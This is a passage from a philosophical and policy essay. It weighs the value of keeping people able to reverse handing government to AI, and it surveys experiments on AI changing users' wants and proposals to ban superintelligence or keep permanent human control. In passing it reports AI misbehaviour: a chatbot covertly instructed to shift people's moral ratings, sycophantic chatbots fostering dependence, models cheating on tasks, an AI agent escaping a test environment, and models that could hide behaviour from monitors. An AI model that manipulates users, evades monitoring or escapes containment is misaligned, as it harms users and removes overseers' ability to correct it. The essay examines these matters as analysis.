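Theories based on actual wants are harder to apply, because the arrangement changed what people want. Suppose Cedarland's founders rate governing themselves at 8 and government by AI at 5, while their great-grandchildren rate them the other way round. The change made things 3 points worse by the founders' wants and 3 points better by their great-grandchildren's. If we judge each generation by its own wants, both score 8, so the change made things neither better nor worse. The table uses this last method, which is the usual one, but it has the odd implication that giving someone a new desire and then satisfying it improves her life. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire every morning for another dose, with free supplies for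 life. Someone who takes it will satisfy thousands of additional strong desires, yet few of us would think her life had improved.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies a similar thought to AI. An AI agent acting on someone's stated goal may gradually weaken her ability to revise it, and having a want satisfied by the system that produced it is not the same as flourishing. Parfit suggested asking instead which whole life a person would prefer. Others ask what she would want if she were well informed and had tried both ways of living. Either question might reveal a loss in Cedarland. But Cedarlanders who spent a year voting on hospitals might find it tedious, while visitors from Ashland might find it humiliating to be governed by machines. If the two groups never agreed, this approach would give no single answer.

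On objective theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, for example, includes political participation. If the good is the act of governing, Birchland has lost as much as Cedarland, and keeping an option it doesn't use has made no difference. The option itself has value only on the view in the last row of the table.

One reason to accept that row is that Cedarlanders are at the mercy of their machines. Philip Pettit and other political philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Many people would feel that Cedarland has the same defect, even after hearing that its machines never misbehave. This is a better case for valuing an unused option than the example of the woman who never opens her full larder. Part of the feeling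 surely comes from doubt that any machine could be so reliable, which is a worry about outcomes. Whatever remains supports valuing only one option, the power to dismiss a ruler, and not extra strains of barley or brands of jam.

### People who would not otherwise have been born

Parfit's non-identity problem, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), casts doubt on whether it makes sense to ask, as we have so far, if Cedarland's people would be better off with the vote. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large public policies change whom people meet, where they live and when they have children. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

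If Cedarland hands its decisions to AI in 2040, by 2200 it may have no inhabitants who would have existed had it kept the vote. If their lives are worth living, these people can't say that the choice made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived. The same reasoning applies if their ancestors used up the soil. This problem is broader than the problem of adaptive preferences because it arises even for successors who bitterly miss what they lack.

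Parfit's own reply was to compare lives without asking whose they are. He held that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This explains well why ruining the soil is wrong. Applying it to Cedarland requires going back to the table, since the people there are worse off only if wellbeing includes something they don't miss. The principle also doesn't cover cases where the number of people differs. Adding up everyone's wellbeing would cover those cases, but it implies that a vast population of lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one of excellent lives.

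A second reply appeals to rights. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept money to conceive a child who will be a slave. The child clearly has a complaint, even though the child would never have existed without the deal and life as a slave might still be worth living. If everyone has a right to a say in how they are governed, Cedarland's people have a similar complaint, whoever they are. They might answer that they would gladly waive the right, but nobody can waive it for them before they are born, and if the arrangement can't be undone, they never get to decide whether to waive it.

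We can also think of later people by the role they will fill. If a mayor promises to make the town's children healthier by 2060, she means whichever children live there then. Caspar Hare argues that it is often reasonable to care about making things better for whoever turns up, and Weiss's rights of generations work similarly. This removes the difficulty about identity, but someone who cares about "our successors" in this sense still needs to know whether more options would be better for them.

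David Boonin, by contrast, accepts that such choices wrong nobody, however strange that sounds. Even if that is true, people alive today could have other reasons to conserve things, including concern for children already born.

Of these replies, only the appeal to rights could give contented people grounds for complaint without first settling what makes their lives go well. It might also cover minds designed to have particular wants. But rights protect particular freedoms, such as voting or leaving, and a right to vote is not a reason to leave people more options in general.

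### How culture might change without anyone deciding

The non-identity problem matters less if wants change within a lifetime, because those affected have already been born. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society through many small steps, even if no AI system tried to seize power. They think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these institutions couldn't function without people. As AI replaces people in these institutions, that need disappears.

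Their account of culture treats songs, customs and beliefs as things that compete to spread, and until now all of them have needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it usually disappeared with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems create ideas, pass them on and select which ones survive, a belief could spread without benefiting the people who hold it. AI could also test new slogans and stories far faster than people can learn to resist the dangerous ones. Companies would offer AI companions with unlimited patience, and anyone who refused to use AI might find it harder to take part in social life.

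Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned if it satisfies what people want. But culture also shapes what people want, a difficulty they acknowledge in a footnote. By their definition, a society could become better aligned if its people came to want whatever its machines provided. They reply that we can still ask how different cultures affect human welfare. We can, but the answer again depends on what welfare is. They also observe that many past cultures would have found it wrong or incomprehensible to treat freedom as a central source of meaning, as the modern West does. This should make us cautious about listing self-government as an objective good for everyone.

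Their forecast may also be mistaken. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. If people's loss of influence damaged the economy or provoked a revolt, AI progress might stall first. But a revolt is less likely if people's wants change as fast as their situation does.

### Experiments on what AI use does to wants

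The best evidence that AI can change what people want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to strengthen or weaken its relationship-seeking behavior, then randomly assigned people to different versions. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had only one conversation.

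At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the distant ones by 11 points out of 100, but after twenty sessions the gap was 4 points. Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions ended the month with a stronger wish for future AI companionship than users of the distant ones, by about 6 points, and were sadder when conversations ended. They were no healthier emotionally or socially. A single conversation had no detectable effect on the wish for companionship a month later. About 23% of all participants in the main trial came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a relationship-seeking model, compared with a distant one, produces one additional such case for every 23 users.

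This is a mild, real-life version of Parfit's drug. If wellbeing is having your wants satisfied, a company that creates a wish for companionship and then meets it has done its customers some good, but if wellbeing is pleasure, the customers got less of it as the month went on.

Moral views can shift too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Each participant then discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a neutral one. On a 9-point scale, ratings the chatbot was told to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4, and ratings it was told to lower went from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes remained two weeks later, when 47 people returned, while ratings in the neutral cases hardly moved.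 Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people repeat a test. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation for the change in ratings. The sample was small, and the chatbot was trying to persuade people, which most assistants are not supposed to do.

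*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested AI assistants that were instructed to stay neutral. It randomly assigned 200 American adults either to discuss someone else's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written text about it. Those who had a conversation then gave personal goals such as success more weight relative to social ones, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 6. The difference had nearly vanished by the next task, which people did without AI. One neutral conversation therefore seems to do little lasting harm. Nobody has yet shown what thousands of them would do, particularly if, as here, three companies' models all shift people's values in the same direction.

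*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live experiment in which a flattering chatbot made people more certain that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. They were also more inclined to use the chatbot again.

In ordinary use, serious cases seem to be rare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Fewer than one in a thousand showed a severe risk that a user was handing over moral judgement to Claude, and the study found no case where this had clearly distorted someone's values. But it looked for signs such as expressions of regret, and a person whose values had really changed would have nothing to regret. Users also rated conversations with more potential for such harm more highly. Approval ratings therefore have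 the same weakness as the widows' reports of their health.

All of these experiments lasted a month or less, and none measured whether people became keener on government by machine. At present most people seem far from Cedarland's contentment. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,198 people in which 49% of responses favoured less AI in government and 19% favoured more. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) mentions an earlier survey in which 25% of respondents would let an AI make important decisions about running their country. Voters have been less keen. In Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo with about 150,000 people, a candidate who promised government by AI lost support between elections and received 516 votes in 2022.

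If support for government by machines rises over the next few decades, it may be because the machines govern well or because people have grown used to them, and a satisfaction survey won't show which. A society that can still vote the machines out could do without them for a few years and see whether it wanted them back.

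## Proposals to ban superintelligence or keep humans in control for good

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 aim to prevent the creation of AI that people can't remove from power. Some would ban superintelligence until certain conditions hold, while others would require people to keep control of AI permanently. Supporters argue that creating superintelligence may be irreversible, so not building it keeps options open. But a lasting ban would deny later generations whatever good superintelligence could do, and permanent human control would prevent them from giving AI systems power of their own, even if they had good reasons to.

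### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, reproduced in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The statement's tens of thousands of signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

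The prohibition would close one option to everybody without restricting ordinary AI tools. It has no end date, and the signatories don't say who would judge whether scientists agree or the public is willing. Both conditions are minimums, so a government could keep the ban after both were met. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites the organisers' polling in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, with 64% agreeing with the statement and 5% supporting the status quo. If that is accurate, public opinion would have to change a lot before anyone could lift the ban.

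The condition about the public concerns consent more than options. One signatory explains in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. Torres (2026) similarly objects in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without asking the people it endangers. As with mirror bacteria, this objection would no longer apply if people agreed to take the risk, however many options they lost as a result.

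### A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have worked out in detail what a ban might involve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would limit how many arithmetic operations a computer may perform to train a new AI model:

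| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations. The treaty would also require anyone with more than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of the time, to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could easily exceed the limit with an unmonitored set of chips this size.

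Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more capable general AI, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Their reason is that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After two years of such progress, the sixteen chips could do in under three months what used to take them two years. After ten years, a run at the limit would match one that once needed about 59,000 times as much computing.

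Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AI, and companies could develop specialised systems. Companies would lose the freedom to train large models, and some researchers would lose the freedom to work in their field. Everyone else, including people not yet born, would lose the option of living with superintelligence while the ban lasted.

The treaty's restrictions might last decades. They have no end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest when governments might lift them. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Lifting the restrictions would also require strong controls on misuse, a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor, and agreement that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. The plan's last stage is the safe creation of superintelligence,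 so MIRI means to postpone the option rather than abolish it.

### The Manchester Compact and OpenAI's moving limits

Britain's proposal names no prohibited technology. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that nations should unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham wants agreement on four points:

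- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The government's AI Security Institute had just warned Burnham in a letter that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The compact would therefore amount to a ban on superintelligence unless researchers find a way to control it.

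The compact would therefore restrict less than MIRI's treaty at first, but its central principle might last longer. MIRI's researchers describe conditions for lifting their ban, whereas Burnham said "always". His government has not yet said how the principle would be enforced, and other countries have yet to agree to it. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argues for going further, because even the creators of the most advanced systems may be unable to control them reliably.

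On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked all leading AI companies to accept shared limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give people's control of the future as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control by building it.

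They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that does no better on average than guessing among 20 equally likely words has a perplexity of 20, so lower is better. Perplexity is closer to a measure of ability than a count of operations is, but nobody can measure it until the model is at least partly trained. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit ability directly, but they count operations because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

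Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is mostly fair to the proposal as it stands, because Constantin found no starting level, inspector or penalty in it. But if those were added, requiring companies to prove each step safe could be quite strict.

| Proposal | What it closes | For how long | Who could reopen it |
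|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | At least until scientists agree and the public supports it | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Superintelligence, large training runs and some research | No end date | The United States and China together |
| OpenAI's limits | Models above a movable threshold | Until developers show adequate safeguards | "Society", with no body named |
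| Manchester Compact | AI that people can't control | Always | Not specified |

### Whether successors could lift a ban

MIRI's proposed treaty is a ban that could be repealed, but at first only by the United States and China, the founding members of its executive council. The council could add members, and every amendment would need the agreement of all of them, so either country could keep the ban in force indefinitely. Countries outside the council could suggest changes and attend a review every three years, but they would have no vote.

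A country could leave the treaty after giving a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or destroy its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Later citizens of India, for example, could therefore leave the treaty without regaining the option to build superintelligence.

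Scher and colleagues want leaving to be this hard because a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal to everyone. A voluntary ban would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. OpenAI makes a similar case for shared limits. It says it paused work on its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause hurt its ability to compete.

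They also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far too high to accept. That seems right if the alternative is a safe delay, but a ban could become permanent. Suppose a future with beneficial superintelligence is worth 100, a future without superintelligence is worth 20, and extinction is worth 0. Building now with a 10% risk has an expected value of 90. Suppose a ban would give researchers time to cut the risk to 1%, but has a probability *e* of never ending. It is then worth

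(1 − *e*) × 99 + *e* × 20,

which is more than 90 only if *e* is below about 11%. If the risk from building now is 50%, the ban is better as long as *e* is below about 62%.

The answer also depends on how good life would be without superintelligence. If that future is worth 50 instead of 20, the ban can have up to an 18% chance of lasting forever and still be better than taking the 10% risk. People who expect a good life without superintelligence can therefore accept a stricter ban than people who think nearly everything worthwhile depends on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues use 10% only as a low estimate, and think companies are not on course to solve alignment in time.

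This calculation leaves out the people who die during the delay, whom Bostrom's timing models count. If humanity lifts a ban in 2060, it regains the option to build superintelligence, but someone who died in 2050 of a disease that superintelligence could have cured has permanently lost the chance to benefit. A ban that a society can reverse can still be irreversible for many of its members, so calling it "the reversible choice" doesn't settle whether to impose it.

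### What people would learn while they waited

Waiting has option value only if it gives people information they can use. Scher and colleagues want governments to spend the time on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power. But their ban covers the systems that people most need to understand, which is why Bostrom would pause only after building the real system. Scher and colleagues would stop earlier because once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another.

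As of 2025, companies could not reliably stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules, or stop models from cheating on the tasks they were given. These unsolved problems in existing models support MIRI's view that research could continue for years without larger ones. The Statement's demand for a scientific consensus may be harder to meet, because a scientist who won't vouch for superintelligence until she has seen one behave safely can't join the consensus while the ban is observed.

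Some AI companies hope that AI will do the alignment research itself, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. They call relying on this plan an irresponsible gamble, though they allow that it might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now.

The plan by Scher and colleagues assumes that governments act before AI can do much of the work of improving AI, which may be soon. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude was already writing more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026 and speeding up work on the next model. Scher and colleagues warned that if existing models could automate much of AI development, governments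 would have to restrict the use of those models as well as the training of new ones. A treaty signed now might therefore have to close off more options than the 2025 draft would.

People would learn more under OpenAI's gradual approach, since they could use each new model to learn something about the next. But this works only if they recognise danger while they can still turn back. Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is sensible, but people might wrongly believe they can monitor a model that is able to hide its behaviour.

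### Powers that enforcers might keep

To enforce the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Governments would locate existing chips using sales records, satellites, informers and undercover operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse these powers.

They reply that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. They write that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They think international oversight, narrow legal powers and openness would reduce the danger from the treaty.

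The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to end the ban. The governments deciding whether the danger had passed would lose their special powers if they decided it had. They would also control who could own large numbers of AI chips, since countries outside the treaty would have no right to them. A council that wanted to keep these powers could always find another safety problem to solve, just as governments have kept finding reasons to postpone destroying the smallpox stocks. The drafters could reduce this temptation by letting a body without enforcement powers judge whether the conditions for lifting the ban had been met.

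The surveillance would cover far fewer people than the recording devices Bostrom imagined. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the prohibited research, and large data centres are easy to see from space. If algorithms kept improving until ordinary home computers were dangerous, enforcement would require watching everyone, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They have the same reason to act early as people who want to stop mirror bacteria before the techniques become common.

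### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

A ban on superintelligence leaves open what people should do if someone eventually builds a safe one. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She cited people familiar with discussions inside the company.

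As Mills describes the argument, once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. Its supporters draw a comparison with driving, saying that people should drive much less if self-driving cars prove safer. Mills also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even when AI would make better decisions.

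Amodei answered that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in Newsweek, in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, that Amodei thinks AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination. He also distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he thinks automating such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. But he would consider slowing some uses to protect jobs, and would limit how far AI can develop more powerful AI by itself.

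Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Leaders of rival companies also rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept one, and Altman called the idea of gradually handing over society's future "terrible". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with this criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

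Dean Ball, who studies long-term strategy at OpenAI, thinks many people in the industry accept a handover of control to AI without wanting one. In a lecture, he said that people share the intuition that it is "inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found this attitude in an employee of a large AI company. The employee saw no likely result other than rule by a benevolent AI once superintelligence existed, and thought it much better than everyone dying, though it was not what he preferred. His view could also be an argument for a ban, since people who think building superintelligence would force them to give up control have a reason not to build it.

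The executives therefore disagree mainly about where ordinary tasks end and government begins, and less about whether AI should govern. Driving a car is a task, but legislatures usually decide how safe every car must be. An AI that allocated a country's hospital beds might be performing a task or governing. It may be more useful to ask whether people can reverse a decision. The comparison with driving gives a good reason to use AI when it does better than people, but no reason to give up the ability to stop using it, since someone who lets a car drive her to work can still sell the car.

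### Anthropic's constitution on power that nobody can take back

Anthropic draws a similar line in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic expects to let AI systems act more independently as people come to trust them. It regards giving them high-stakes power that nobody could revoke as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid doing so now wherever possible.

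By saying "now" rather than Burnham's "always", Anthropic leaves the decision to people who know more. Under a permanent principle of human control, it would already be made for them. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Of the imaginary countries, Anthropic would allow Birchland, where people can take decisions back by a vote, but not Cedarland, where they can't.

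However, a constitution for a model doesn't bind a society, so a government could still grant another company's AI irrevocable power. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critical article in the California Law Review, points out that Anthropic's constitution doesn't fully cover some specialised Claude models, and that Anthropic has said models for the American military might not receive the same training. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the document, explains that the company relies mostly on the model's judgement and keeps fixed rules for a few especially dangerous actions.

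Anthropic can also rewrite the document, and expects to as it learns more. This is a good way to preserve options, but mainly for Anthropic. Mowshowitz objects in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the company doesn't say who must approve changes. In another copy of the essay, he asks Anthropic to promise to consult at least Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character there, and the latest version of Claude, and to say publicly if it overrides either. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that the language of constitutions and virtue risks hiding who has power over what AI does. Claude's users have no way to change its constitution, while citizens usually have some way to change a political one.

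### What permanent human control would rule out

Under permanent human control, people will sometimes wrongly overrule a good AI government. Suppose these mistakes would lose 1% of the good the government could do, while a bad AI government that nobody could remove would destroy all of it. The power to remove an AI government is then worth keeping if the chance that it turns out bad is above about 1%. The AI Security Institute warns that nobody can ensure that today's models behave as intended, so an estimate below 1% would be hard to defend.

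That estimate could change, and a principle that holds "always" doesn't allow for that. People in the future might have strong evidence that a certain system was reliable, and might want to give it the kind of independence that judges have, so that a president could not order it to rule in her favour. If they came to believe that some AI systems had interests that mattered morally, they might also think it unjust to exclude those systems from power forever.

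The best argument for making such a grant irrevocable comes from Schelling's reasoning. An AI that enforced a ban on coups would deter plotters better if nobody could switch it off, since plotters would otherwise try to seize the switch. But as with automatic nuclear retaliation, nobody could stop the system if it made a mistake, such as treating a lawful election as a coup.

Human control also includes control by a dictator or a handful of executives, so a principle that only required *some* human to be in charge could protect even the worst rulers. Burnham partly avoids this problem by saying that elected governments should shape AI's future, and Amodei does so by insisting on legitimacy.

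A rule against irrevocably giving power to AI is easier to correct than the act it forbids, just as a ban on mirror bacteria is easier to correct than the results of creating them. This supports Anthropic's position of not giving AI such power now better than it supports a permanent ban, because the argument depends on future people being free to repeal the rule. The argument is also weaker if people in power can use the delay to make their own rule permanent.

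People may also lose control without granting it to anyone. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar worry from Altman and Brockman, that a system far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned. The people of Birchland could vote to take back their hospitals and find that no one knew how to run them anymore. To preserve that option, they would have to keep training administrators they didn't expect to need and occasionally let them run a hospital.
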